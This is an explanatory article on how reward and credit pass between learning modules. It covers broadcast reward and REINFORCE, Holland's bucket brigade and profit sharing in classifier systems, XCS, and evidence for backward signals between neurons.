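# How one learned module comes to reward another in a hierarchy of learners

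## What does it mean for one learned module to reward another?

Many learning systems have several parts that each do some of the learning. A brain has regions and neurons that change with experience. An artificial neural network has layers of simple units with adjustable connections, and a software firm may chain several language models so that one searches, another summarises and another writes the answer. A module is any part that changes its own behaviour in response to feedback. Usually, feedback from outside the system depends only on the final output, so modules further back need another source. One possible source is the modules nearer the output, which could reward the modules that supply their inputs.

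Suppose a fruit-picking robot has three modules in a row. Detector A picks out a red patch in the camera image and signals interpreter B. B classifies the patch as a ripe apple and signals actor C, which closes the gripper. When an apple lands in the basket, the robot receives a reward of 10. C is downstream of B, meaning nearer the output, and A is upstream of both. Only C's action touches the apple, which raises the question of what A and B should learn from.

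The 10 alone is not enough to judge whether A signalled correctly. If A signalled correctly but the gripper slipped, the missing reward is no evidence against A. Or A may have signalled a red leaf, and C may have closed on an apple that happened to hang behind it.

External reward is feedback from outside the system on how well the whole system did, in this case the 10. Reinforcement is the effect of a reward on behaviour. It makes whatever a module did shortly before more likely, or less likely if the signal is bad. Credit is the share of praise or blame that one module receives and learns from. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements of a strategy made of interacting pieces, such as rules, people or network units.

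One module can reward another without either of them enjoying anything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described reward mechanically in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his account, if one agent helped to arouse another, reward makes it easier for the first to arouse the second again, and perhaps harder for it to arouse others. Similarly, C rewards B when C sends back a signal that B's learning rule treats as it would treat external reward. But because C is also a learner, its signal can change with experience, and nothing so far guarantees that the signal tracks apples.

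### Which moment, and which part

The 10 does not show when the robot did the useful thing. The robot may have signalled, waited, swung the arm and signalled again before the apple dropped. Andrew Barto pointed out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995) that such feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the system has done so far. Working out which moments deserve the credit is called temporal credit assignment, and working out which parts of the system deserve it is called structural credit assignment.

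Minsky ran into both problems with the Snarc, a machine of forty agents with more or less random connections between them. After each success, a reward made every agent more likely to arouse the same recipients again. The Snarc quickly learned easy problems. But in a complicated maze, a typical agent would suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another. The reward strengthened both, so the effects tended to cancel out. Rewarding only the last few moments before success would have avoided this, but the machine could then have learned only short solutions.

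Language models have the same problem today. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that common training methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes a task with dozens of turns to fail, the correct actions after it are penalized as much as the mistake.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, separated the two questions for teams of language models that discuss a problem over several rounds. Each team member has a fixed role, and after each round another module condenses the discussion into a shared summary. A language-model critic scores the contributions. A role's credit is its average score over the rounds, and a round's credit is the score of its summary. The method then rewrites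 the instructions for only the weakest roles and rounds. On medical exam questions and a broad knowledge test, rewriting the instructions for roles alone or summaries alone raised accuracy, and rewriting both raised it most. The full method beat the original team in 20 of 24 combinations of model, test and team design. The credit can be no better than the critic's judgment of who helped. Such teams also raise structural questions that the robot does not. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists messages, tool calls and the decision to start another agent among the things that need credit.

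In a strict chain like A, B, C, the two questions are nearly the same, because each module acts once and in a fixed order. *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues, 2021) uses this by treating each layer of a neural network as one step in a short game. The layer's output is the move, the reward is zero until the network makes its prediction, and the last reward depends on the prediction error. For the robot, the rewards would be 0, 0, 10.

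### Three ways to reach A and B

Broadcasting is the simplest method. The robot sends the same reward of 10 to all three modules, and each becomes more inclined to do what it just did. No module needs any information about the others.

The robot can instead send each module a derivative, which measures how much the result would change if that module's output changed slightly. If B passes on a confidence of 0.6 that the apple is ripe, the derivative shows whether that 0.6 should rise or fall, and how strongly. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes these derivatives for every unit by working backwards from the error at the output.

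Credit can also pass from C to B and from B to A. Suppose C receives a reward of 10 and passes 6 to B, and B passes 3 to A. If each module loses what it gives, A, B and C end up with 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the original 10. John Holland's bucket brigade, a scheme for programs made of many small rules, works roughly like this. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes a related idea without any transfer, in which a unit learns to strengthen its own outgoing connections.

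### Why broadcasting works on average and drowns in noise

Broadcasting has the longest history of the three in neural networks. As Barto recounts in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer in 1954, and Minsky described an analogue version in his dissertation the same year. In 1972 A. Harry Klopf conjectured that single neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections according to the reward or punishment that follows its firing, which would make a whole network a team of small reinforcement learners.

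The usual learning rule for such a team is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Chung (2023), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, writes it out for a unit that either fires (H = 1) or stays silent (H = 0). After each trial, the weight on an input S changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha \, R \, (H - p) \, S$$

where α is a small step size, R is the broadcast reward and p is the probability that the unit fires on that input. If the unit fired, H − p is positive, and a positive reward makes firing more likely next time. If it stayed silent, H − p is negative, and the same reward makes silence more likely. Over many trials R(H − p) averages out to the covariance of R and H, which measures how far the reward tends to be higher when the unit fires. If A's signal makes no difference to the apples, the covariance is zero and the pushes on A cancel. If the signal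 helps, they add up in the right direction. Gupta and colleagues show that these local updates are unbiased: on average they follow the gradient of the whole network's expected reward.

However, the average can take many trials to emerge. Suppose n modules each flip a coin between +1 and −1, and the reward is the sum of the flips. A module can estimate its own effect by multiplying the reward by its own flip. The estimate averages 1, which is correct, but its variance is n − 1, all of it from the other modules' flips. Reducing the standard error to one half takes eight trials with three modules and 4,000 trials with 1,001 modules.

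In a harsher example from Chung, 99 townspeople who know nothing about two candidates for mayor vote by flipping coins. Everyone then receives the same reward, next year's economy. Suppose one resident votes for John, Peter wins, and the economy does badly. REINFORCE wrongly makes that resident less likely to vote for John. A single vote decides the election only if the other 98 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the resident is learning from noise. In a town of 9,999, a single vote would be decisive only about 0.8% of the time.

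Gupta and colleagues trained networks of units with continuous outputs on handwritten digits and Boston house prices. When all the units learned from one broadcast error, the networks did clearly worse than the same networks under backpropagation. Subtracting an estimate of the expected reward, the standard way to reduce noise, did not help. To find out whether the noise or the goal was the problem, they averaged each update over as many as 50 runs of the network on the same example. With 50 runs, the networks learned nearly as fast as under backpropagation, which showed that the problem was noise from the other units' random choices and not the goal. A three-layer network of on-off units did eventually reach backpropagation's accuracy on the digits, above 99%, after roughly 10,000 passes through the data. On a stream of examples where each closely resembled the last, networks trained with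 the broadcast error learned steadily, while those trained with backpropagation failed to learn.

Chung attributes the slowness to the units all varying their behaviour independently and to their all being evaluated by a single number. One remedy is to coordinate the variation. If residents see which way the majority leans and follow it, they will all connect the bad year with Peter. Chung (2020), in *MAP Propagation Algorithm*, tried a version in hindsight, in which each resident learns as if they had voted for the winner. This method solved common test tasks about as fast as backpropagation. Derivatives and payments address the second cause by giving each module its own signal.

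### Local and global reward

Giving a module its own reward signal also has a drawback, which Minsky illustrated with a story in *Local Responsibility*, another section of *The Society of Mind*. Alice owns a wholesale store and asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles lands a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and the firm cannot deliver. Checking the stock was Bill's job, so Alice has reason to punish Bill, but it is less clear whether Charles should be rewarded.

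Under what Minsky calls local reward, Charles should be rewarded, since Bill asked for sales and Charles made them. Under global reward he gets nothing, because only work that serves the top-level goal counts. This is stricter than a broadcast, which would send the same bad result to everyone and rely on averages to separate useful work from useless work. Minsky's global scheme requires machinery that a local scheme doesn't need, to identify which agents connect to the top-level goal through an unbroken chain of achieved subgoals.

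Learning is faster under local reward because Charles learns something from every order, whatever happens in the warehouse, and everyone can get better at their own job at the same time. Under global reward, Charles learns nothing on a day when anything along the chain fails. But global reward is better at teaching responsibility. If Charles is rewarded only when the radios arrive, he could learn, in time, to check the inventory himself, whereas under local reward he is rewarded for following orders even if the radios never arrive. Minsky thought global reward was the right policy when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time, and he supposed that minds have both options and choose between them.

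The robot faces the same trade-off. If B credits A for every clear red patch, A learns quickly, even on days when the gripper jams, but it will also keep signalling red leaves for as long as B credits them. Payments are meant to keep rewards local while tying them to the harvest. Each transfer involves only two neighbours, but over time C can pass on only what the apples bring in.

### Selection and instruction

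Learning from reward is selectionist, meaning that variation arises first and consequences then determine which variants are kept. In experiments Edward Thorndike published in 1898, cats clawed and bit at everything in a puzzle box until some movement opened the door. Over repeated trials their escape times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Nobody showed the cats which movement to make. An instructive signal, by contrast, specifies the direction of change, as when a teacher guides a pupil's hand or a derivative supplies the sign and size of a correction. Demski attributes the difference to the fact that a system that learns to act receives the payoff only for what it did, not for what it might have done. A system that learns to predict receives the actual outcome and can shift its predictions towards it.

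Selection can also work on whole robots. A builder could keep the ones that pick the most apples, copy them with small changes and scrap the others. Demski compares this to customers choosing between companies, and compares credit inside a system to a company's bonuses and dismissals. Outer selection doesn't have to divide the 10 among A, B and C, but it needs many robots and a full trial to judge each one.

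Inside a single robot, selection works only if the modules vary what they do. Under the REINFORCE rule, if B gives the same reading every time, H equals p, and a reward of 10 or of 10,000 changes nothing. B therefore has to try different readings, which adds to the noise that A and C have to learn through. Selection and instruction overlap somewhat, because REINFORCE's trial-and-error updates average out to a gradient that backpropagation would compute directly. On any single trial, though, they differ widely, because a reward of 6 from C makes B's last reading more likely but doesn't show whether another reading would have earned 8.

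## How does reward travel back along a chain of rules?

The idea of modules passing reward to each other goes back to classifier systems, which John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1976. A classifier system is a learning program made of many small if-then rules, called classifiers. Each rule is a module because the system keeps a number for it, its strength, which rises and falls with the reward the rule receives. According to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), Holland and Judith Reitman built the first one in 1978. Two years later Holland gave it a new way of sharing out reward, the bucket brigade, named after the lines of firefighters who pass buckets of water to each other.

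### Rules, messages and bids

The rules communicate through a message list, a shared list of short strings of 0s and 1s. Some messages come from sensors and others from rules that fired a moment before. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that can also contain #, which matches either 0 or 1, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. A rule whose condition matches a message can fire, posting its own message or triggering an action.

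In the fruit-picking robot, A would be a rule that matches camera messages containing a red patch. B's condition would match the message that A posts, and C's condition would match B's. But a system with many rules usually has several that match at the same moment. B might have a rival that classifies the same patch as a leaf. Holland settled such conflicts with an auction. Each cycle runs as follows in Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*:

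1. Every matching rule makes a bid, which is its strength times its specificity times a constant c. Specificity is the number of positions in the condition that are not #, and c is well below 1, for instance 1/8.
2. The highest bidders fire and post their messages.
3. Each winner loses its bid. The rules that posted the messages it matched receive that bid in equal shares.
4. If external reward arrives, the rules active at that moment divide it equally.

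Holland likens each rule to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers, with the outside world as the final consumer. A rule keeps its strength only if, on average, it receives at least as much as it pays. The system needs no record of long sequences, because a rule pays when it fires and is paid one step later. Versions differ. Bull notes that in Holland's 1986 account, only the rule behind the last output received the external reward, and many systems choose the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win.

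The payments change each rule's strength, which determines both which rule acts now and which rules reproduce. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, picks two parent rules, favouring strong ones. It cuts both at the same point and swaps the ends. For example, the conditions 11#0 and 0#01, cut in the middle, give 1101 and 0##0. After a few random changes, the offspring replace existing rules, mostly weak ones.

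Holland expected the auction to produce useful divisions of labour. Suppose a general rule classifies every red patch as an apple. It is often wrong but profits often enough to survive. A more specific rule then appears that classifies flat red patches as leaves. It usually wins the auction for those patches because more specific rules bid more. The general rule pays nothing when it loses, so it avoids wasting bids on leaves. Both rules benefit, although neither pays the other.

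### The payments worked through

Let S_i be the strength of rule i in a chain of n rules. If all the rules are equally specific, the specificity can be absorbed into c, and every bid is simply c times the rule's strength. Each time the chain runs, a rule in the middle pays its own bid and receives the next rule's:

$$S_i \leftarrow S_i - cS_i + cS_{i+1}$$

The last rule receives the external reward R in place of a bid:

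$$S_n \leftarrow S_n - cS_n + R$$

The strengths stop changing when every rule receives exactly as much as it gives up. For the last rule, this means cS_n = R, so S_n = R/c. For the rule before it, cS_{n−1} = cS_n, so its strength is also R/c. The same step repeats back to the start of the chain, so at equilibrium every rule has strength R/c, however far it is from the reward.

Suppose that R = 10 and c = 0.1 for the robot. All three rules start with zero strength and have no rivals, every trial ends with an apple in the basket, and each trial's updates use the strengths from before that trial. After the first trial, C has a strength of 10. In the second, C passes 1 to B and receives another 10, which leaves C with 19 and B with 1. In the third, C passes 1.9 to B, and B passes 0.1 to A.

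| Trials | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 26.4 | 65.1 |
| 30 | 58.9 | 81.6 | 95.8 |
| At rest | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After three trials the strengths add up to 30, the total reward received so far. Later the total grows more slowly, because A starts to give up strength in bids too. A responds to the camera's message, which no rule posted, so A's bid leaves the system. Once the strengths settle, each trial adds 10 at C and removes 10 at A.

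### Why long chains learn slowly

A received its first credit, only 0.1 points, on the third trial. Holland puts the delay at about n repetitions for a rule n steps before the reward, but this is only the delay until the first credit arrives. With c = 0.1, that first credit is ten times smaller for each step back from the reward, so the first rule in a chain of ten would receive a hundred-millionth of a point on the tenth trial.

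Rules further from the end of the chain take longer to reach a useful strength. After n trials, the strength of the kth rule from the end (k is 1 for C and 2 for B) is R/c times the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability c. In the robot, C passes half its final strength after 7 trials, B after 17 and A after 27. Each further step back adds about 1/c trials, or 10 in the robot, so the first rule in a chain of ten would need almost a hundred.

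Raising c speeds this up. With c = 0.5, A would already have 2.5 after three trials, on the way to a final strength of 20. But when the gripper slips, C gives up its bid and receives nothing, so it loses half its strength if c is 0.5 and a tenth if c is 0.1. A small c makes strength an average over many trials, so a single slip changes it less, but it also responds more slowly.

The delay benefits A and B. B receives C's bid before C succeeds or fails at getting the apple into the basket, so one slip of the gripper doesn't reduce B's income that day. C's bids, and therefore B's income, shrink only if C keeps failing. Under broadcasting, every slip affects A and B immediately.

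Holland's remedy for slow chains was a rule that stays active from start to finish. For example, the route home and the errands along the way change from day to day, but one general "going home" rule stays active until arrival, when it receives a share of the reward. The next time the plan starts, that rule passes some of its share to whichever rule activated it. In the robot, a "harvest" rule that A activates and that stays active until the apple would split the first reward of 10 with C, then pass 0.5 to A at the start of the second trial, however many rules lay between A and the apple. The rules in the middle would still have to wait for reward to pass back along the chain in the usual way.

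Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, suggested arranging behaviour in levels, so that reward travels back along short chains even when the whole sequence of actions is long. In a visit to a restaurant, entering, getting a table and eating would form one chain, and finding and opening the door would form another below it. A different approach gives each rule a trace, a fading mark that shows how recently it fired, and updates all the marked rules at once. Drugowitsch and Barry, in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, mention an early proposal, presented without results, to add traces to the bucket brigade.

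### Sharing the final reward instead

Holland and Reitman's first system had no payments between rules. It recorded which rules had acted since the last reward and adjusted all of them when the next one arrived. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, turned this older idea into a simple scheme called profit sharing and compared it with the bucket brigade. Every rule that fired during an episode, the stretch between two external rewards, is updated by

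$$S_i \leftarrow S_i - cS_i + cR$$

In the robot, A, B and C would each have a strength of 1 after the first apple, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, and all would settle at 10. No rule needs a downstream rule to gain strength first. For a fair comparison, Grefenstette also multiplied the external reward by c in the bucket brigade, so that its strengths settle at R rather than R/c.

Profit sharing is a form of broadcasting that reaches only the rules that fired. It needs a list of those rules and a sensible choice of episode. If a chess program received a reward for each captured piece, a move that prepared a checkmate twenty moves later would get no credit for the checkmate, because the next capture would end the episode. Grefenstette also warned that profit sharing may not work well when many rules fire in parallel, whereas the bucket brigade handles that easily.

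The first experiment was a game of three moves, which Grefenstette suggests picturing as the end of a game of Othello. Half the games start in a position that leads to a big win, worth 1,000. The other half start in a position where the system soon has to choose between a safe rule that leads to a small win, worth 300, and a losing rule that leads to a defeat, worth 0. The same finishing rule makes the last move in both the big win and the defeat. The genetic algorithm was off, so only the rules' strengths could change.

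After 1,000 games under the bucket brigade, the losing rule had a strength of 644 and the safe rule had 300. A rule's chance of firing was proportional to its bid, so the system would then have picked the losing rule about two times in three. Under profit sharing, the losing rule's strength had fallen to 4 and the safe rule's was again 300. The average reward was 526 with the bucket brigade and 628 with profit sharing, out of a possible 650.

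The losing rule did well because the finishing rule paid it. The finishing rule was rich from its big wins and bid the same amount in both positions. In the robot, a second interpreter that sends C after red plastic balls would likewise collect the same bid from C as B does for apples. A payment reflects the buyer's average success over all the occasions when it fires, so a buyer that cannot tell good occasions from bad ones pays the same for both. The losing rule is in much the same position as Minsky's salesman Charles, who under local reward earns praise for an order that the warehouse cannot fill.

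More training would not have helped, since the strengths had largely settled. But the example was built to expose the problem, and Grefenstette points out that the two schemes give the same result in many cases.

The second experiment was harder. The system had to cross a grid of 288 states in eight steps, choosing left, straight or right each time. The rewards at the far side ranged from 0 to 1,000. Early choices mattered, because from some starting points nearly every step had to go the same way to reach the best squares. This time the genetic algorithm was on, and each system could hold 128 rules. The final rules earned 468 with the bucket brigade and 632 with profit sharing, averaged over five runs. Random moves earned 250, the average of the rewards. Grefenstette did not consider this conclusive, because the results depend on many settings that nobody had much experience tuning.

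A year later, Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, also questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate. They explored two variants, each with a fixed list of rules and with a genetic algorithm that had to discover the rules. One variant combined the bucket brigade with backwards averaging, a different way of carrying reward back over a sequence, and with chunking, which groups classifiers into larger units. It did better on simple mazes in limited experiments, but this is weak evidence for any one change because the variant made several at once.

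According to *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems*, the bucket brigade needs less memory and less computation at its busiest moments than profit sharing, but profit sharing typically performs clearly better. Noise did not overwhelm profit sharing in Grefenstette's tests, probably because only one rule fired at each step and the chains had three or eight steps. With a thousand rules active at once, it would have the same noise problem as any other broadcast reward signal.

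### One rule or a whole set

Holland's systems breed single rules, which is called the Michigan approach after Holland's university. Stephen Smith, at the University of Pittsburgh, instead bred whole lists of rules, which became known as the Pittsburgh approach. His system, LS-1, has each list play a game, gives the whole list one score and copies the lists that score well. In *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search* (Smith, 1983), LS-1 bet at poker about as well as an earlier learning program that relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge of the game.

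The difference is the unit of selection, which is what the process keeps or discards. If the unit is a single rule, every rule needs its own measure of worth, which payments or profit sharing must supply. That measure can be wrong, as with the losing rule, and then the genetic algorithm breeds from the wrong parents. A and C also compete for places in the same population, even though they need each other to pick an apple. Bull reports that the genetic algorithm in Holland and Reitman's system tended to fill the population with copies of one general rule. Holland and Reitman had to breed the rules for each of the system's two actions separately to keep both kinds.

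Selecting whole lists of rules is outer selection, as with the builder who keeps the best robots. A list that contains a losing rule scores badly, whatever reward neighbouring rules would have passed to that rule. Credit still reaches smaller groups indirectly, because a pair of rules that works well together tends to appear in high-scoring lists and so spreads with them. In each generation, though, Grefenstette's version of LS-1 had to test 50 lists of 64 rules on 20 tasks each, or 1,000 tasks in total, before it could select anything.

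Breeding whole lists of rules worked well on the grid of 288 states. The basic version, which chose at random whenever several rules matched, earned 724 out of 1,000. Choosing among matching rules by their profit-sharing strengths raised this to 791. Grefenstette's own system, RUDI, also sorted each list by bucket-brigade strength before cutting and recombining it. Rules that fire in the same chain drift towards the same bucket-brigade strength, so sorting placed them near each other and made offspring likelier to inherit a working chain intact. RUDI earned 943.

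The comparison with single-rule breeding is uneven, since 50 lists of 64 rules hold far more material than 128 rules. The gains from 724 to 791 to 943 are better evidence because those systems had the same number and size of lists. These gains show that selecting whole lists and assigning credit inside each list work together. The bucket brigade measured a rule's usefulness poorly, but it was a good guide to which rules belong together.

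### Rewarding accuracy instead of income

Holland's full system had some practical success. Bull's introduction, *Learning Classifier Systems*, describes a 60-rule version that David Goldberg trained, over about 1,000 days of simulated operation, to control a gas pipeline and detect leaks. But other researchers struggled to get the behaviour Holland had envisaged, and interest faded. Stewart Wilson, who had earlier proposed the hierarchy of short chains, developed the systems that revived the field in the 1990s.

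In Holland's scheme, all the rules in a chain settle at the same strength, so a rule at the start of a long detour looks as good as one at the start of a direct route. Wilson was the first to make strength depend on distance from the reward. His ZCS, a simplified system from 1994, multiplies the amount passed back at each step by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 and the external reward scaled as in Grefenstette's version, C would settle at 10, B at 9 and A at 8.1.

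XCS, from 1995, changed what counts as a good rule. Each rule keeps a prediction p of the payoff that will follow when it fires, and a running estimate ε of how far off that prediction tends to be. When the payoff P arrives, the rule updates both:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta\,(|P - p| - \varepsilon), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta\,(P - p)$$

where β is a small step size. P is the external reward or, if the task goes on, the discounted value of the best prediction available at the next step. A rule counts as fully accurate if its error stays below a set threshold, and its accuracy falls steeply above that. Its chance of breeding depends on its accuracy compared with the other rules that matched and proposed the same action. How much it earns no longer matters for breeding. The predictions are still used to choose actions, so XCS separates the two jobs that strength did in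 Holland's system.

In XCS, if Grefenstette's finishing rule applied in the winning and losing positions equally often, its prediction would hover around 500, with an error of about 500. Two narrower rules, one for each position, would predict 1,000 and 0 with almost no error. XCS would breed from both narrower rules, including the one that predicts 0, because their predictions are accurate. The losing rule would then learn from a prediction of 0, and the system would choose the safe rule.

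In this scheme an upstream rule still learns from what comes next in the chain, but the downstream rule no longer gives anything up. Judging rules by accuracy also had a partial precedent. Bull points out that Holland and Reitman's first system already cut the strength of rules that predicted too much reward, and suggests that dropping this in favour of accumulated income was perhaps the most significant change Holland made.

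XCS solved a number of standard test problems optimally and became widely used in data mining. But its reliance on accuracy is a weakness in noisy tasks, where even a good rule can have a large prediction error. Bull cites work in which the older, income-based ZCS did better than XCS on some noisy problems. Long chains also remained a problem for XCS, which had difficulty finding the best solution in Woods-14, a test maze that requires a long series of moves before any reward.

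## Can a module learn only from how much others use it?

In the bucket brigade, B learns from an amount that C passes to it. Suppose instead that C passes nothing, and the only information B gets is whether C relies on B's signal more or less than before. B is then like a baker who never hears customers' opinions but can still count how many loaves sell after changing the recipe.

### Trial changes in a neuron

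A neuron receives signals through connections called synapses, mostly on short branches called dendrites. It sends its own signals down a long fibre, the axon, to synapses on other neurons. Harris (2008), in *Stability of the fittest*, proposed that what happens at a neuron's output synapses determines which changes at its input synapses last. In steps:

1. During learning, some of the neuron's input synapses change temporarily.
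2. The neuron therefore fires in a different pattern.
3. The new pattern may or may not lead the neuron's output synapses to strengthen.
4. If they strengthen, a chemical signal travels back along the axon and makes the recent input changes permanent. Otherwise, the changes fade.

Harris calls these backward signals retroaxonal. The neuron's ordinary electrical signals travel along the axon in the other direction.

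In the robot, B might start to use a patch's roundness as well as its colour. If C then does better when it follows B, C will rely more on B, and B will keep the change. B needs no information about apples for this, because C has already learned from them. B could shape A in the same way, by relying on A more or less.

The backward signal arrives after the change and affects only whether it lasts, so the module learns by selection, as Thorndike's cats did. If twenty inputs changed at once and only three of the changes helped, a stronger output would preserve all twenty, whereas an instructive signal would give each input its own correction. The signal must also arrive before the change fades, so output synapses that take a day to strengthen can't preserve a trial change that fades within an hour.

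There is also some noise, since an output synapse may strengthen because of something another neuron did. But only events at a neuron's own targets affect it, so there should be less noise than under broadcasting. Step 3 is a bigger worry, because the scheme teaches B something useful only if C relies more on B for good reasons.

### What a neuron is worth

The neural marketplace, a mathematical model from 2014, builds on Harris's hypothesis and compares the brain to supply networks in a free market. A small number of "consumer" neurons learn directly from fast error signals. A larger number of "producer" neurons compete to supply the consumers with information and learn only from slow retroaxonal signals, which come from the consumers and from other producers.

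The model measures performance by a loss, a number that rises as the network does worse. A producer's worth is the amount by which the loss would rise if that producer fell silent:

$$W_i = L_{\text{without } i} - L_{\text{with } i}$$

A producer can't find this out by falling silent, because it never sees the loss. But the strength of its connections can stand in for it, as a simple case shows. Suppose one consumer multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, and the loss is half the average squared error. Once the consumer has found the best weights, its remaining error is unrelated to any of the inputs, since otherwise adjusting a weight would reduce the loss further. If producer i now falls silent, the error changes by w_i x_i, and the loss rises by

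$$W_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_i^2 \, E[x_i^2]$$

where E[x_i²] is the average of the producer's squared activity. If that average is 1, a producer with a weight of 0.4 is worth 0.08, and one with a weight of 0.8 is worth 0.32. The formula contains only the strength of the connection and the activity passing through it, and both are present at the synapse. No neuron has to work out what the whole network would do without producer i.

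The formula holds only after the consumer has adjusted. A producer that has just begun to send something useful still has its old weight, so a slow signal works better here than a fast one. In the model, slow signals let many producers try out changes at once, each guided by an estimate of its own worth. Simulations supported the model's approximations and showed the learning rule at work. This is evidence that neurons could learn this way if they had such signals, but not that they have them.

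Worths defined like this need not add up to the total. Suppose two producers send identical signals, and the consumer gives each a weight of 0.5 instead of the 1 it would give a single producer. A sole supplier would be worth 0.5. Each of the pair is worth only 0.125, which makes 0.25 together, although silencing both would still lose 0.5. A producer therefore gains by sending something that no other producer sends. In a strict chain, the worths add up to too much. If A, B or C falls silent, the robot picks no apple, so each is worth the full 10, and together they are worth 30. Payments that split the 10 into 3, 3 and 4 cannot match these values.

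A signal about use can also be inaccurate. *Cortical prediction markets* (2014) treats neurons as traders and defines a neuron's usefulness as how much of its output the downstream neurons use. A neuron has no access to this quantity, so in the model it relies on feedback connections as a record of it. The paper compares this to musicians, who earn money from sales and not from every download. It acknowledges in a footnote that recorded use may be higher or lower than true use.

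Even a perfect record of use would not have corrected Grefenstette's losing rule, because the finishing rule did respond to it every time. In the neural marketplace, the consumers' error signals reduce this problem, but only as far as the consumers can distinguish good inputs from bad ones.

### Backward signals in real neurons

For credit to pass back through a chain of neurons, a signal has to cross the synapse from the target to the end of the axon, travel back along the axon, and change the neuron's inputs. It then has to cross another synapse to reach the next neuron back. Neuroscientists know much more about some of these steps than others.

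Signals do cross synapses backwards. *Listening in Reverse*, a 2026 review, divides them into molecules that diffuse across the gap and proteins that physically link the two cells. As circuits mature, these signals help remove weak or misplaced contacts. In the developing visual system, axon branches become more stable when they fire in step with their target. *BDNF signaling in correlation-dependent structural plasticity in the developing visual system* (2023) tested whether this depends on brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that supports the growth of neurons. When the researchers soaked up the BDNF around the cells, firing in step no longer stabilised the branches. BDNF is therefore a good candidate for the backward signal, but the signal's identity remains unsettled.

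There is also strong evidence that signals travel along axons during development. BDNF belongs to a family of proteins called neurotrophins. The tissues that neurons connect to typically make these proteins, which act on the ends of the axons (Pathak and Carter, 2017, *Retrograde apoptotic signaling by the p75 neurotrophin receptor*). Developing neurons compete for such signals, and the losers die. The targets therefore select whole neurons, whereas Harris's hypothesis concerns single changes within a neuron that survives.

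An experiment on tadpoles came closer. Du and Poo (2004), in *Rapid BDNF-induced retrograde synaptic modification in a developing retinotectal system*, applied BDNF to the brain region where axons from the eye end. This strengthened the retinal cells' output synapses. The same cells' input synapses in the eye soon strengthened too, because their dendrites gained receptors, and the cells fired more in response to light. Du and Poo compared the process to backpropagation, and theorists have since built models in which backward signals reproduce the derivatives that backpropagation computes.

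Researchers later repeated this kind of experiment with electrical stimulation, which can weaken synapses as well as strengthen them. When a retinal cell's output synapses became stronger or weaker, its input synapses changed in the same direction. The effect lasted about 20 minutes, or up to an hour when the stimulation came in spaced bursts. It didn't spread to neighbouring retinal cells whose outputs had stayed the same. A drug that breaks up the transport tracks inside axons prevented the effect, which suggests that something physically travels back along the axon.

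Still, the tadpole results differ from what Harris proposed. Under that hypothesis, when a neuron's output grows stronger, the neuron keeps whatever change its inputs have just undergone. If it had tentatively weakened a misleading input, that input should stay weaker. In the tadpoles, stronger outputs made the inputs stronger, which is closer to strengthening the neuron's connections overall than to preserving a particular change that helped.

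*Retrograde Plasticity and Differential Competition of Bipolar Cell Dendrites and Axons* (Johnson and Kerschensteiner, 2014) gives evidence of competition in mice bred so that some cells in the retina could barely release their chemical signal. The silenced cells gained fewer inputs when their neighbours were active, and active cells gained more when their neighbours were silenced. A cell's output therefore affected how many inputs it gained, but the effect depended on its neighbours' output. The silenced cells' axons, which send the signal, formed fewer synapses whether or not their neighbours were active. These axons occupy separate territories on their targets, so the experiment doesn't show how producers behave when they compete for the same spot.

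Until recently, nobody had directly tested whether BDNF on a cortical neuron's axon affects its distant cell body. In *BDNF/TrkB signaling endosomes in axons coordinate CREB/mTOR activation and protein synthesis* (2023), Moya-Alvarado, Tiburcio-Felix and colleagues grew cortical neurons from rats and mice in a chamber with two compartments, with the cell bodies in one and axons growing through narrow grooves into the other. After 48 hours with BDNF on the axons alone, the neurons had more dendrites with more branches. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked either the BDNF receptor on the axons or CREB, a protein that switches genes on in the cell nucleus.

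The combination of neurotrophins and CREB that Harris suggested in 2008 does therefore exist in cortical neurons. But the researchers supplied the BDNF themselves, and they measured growth in a dish, not learning. The increase was also statistically clear only when they neutralised the BDNF that the neurons released around their own cell bodies, and in a brain that BDNF would be present.

*PLC-γ-Ca2+ pathway regulates axonal TrkB endocytosis and is required for long-distance propagation* (2024) identified a calcium pathway needed to carry the BDNF signal over long distances. BDNF normally speeds up backward transport in axons, but *Impaired BDNF-TrkB trafficking and signalling in Down syndrome basal forebrain neurons* (2026) found that this effect is impaired in neurons from a mouse model of Down syndrome. Another growth factor slows the transport, as the title of *Ciliary neurotrophic factor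 slows axonal transport of signalling endosomes* (2026) indicates. Transport along an axon therefore depends on which proteins its targets supply.

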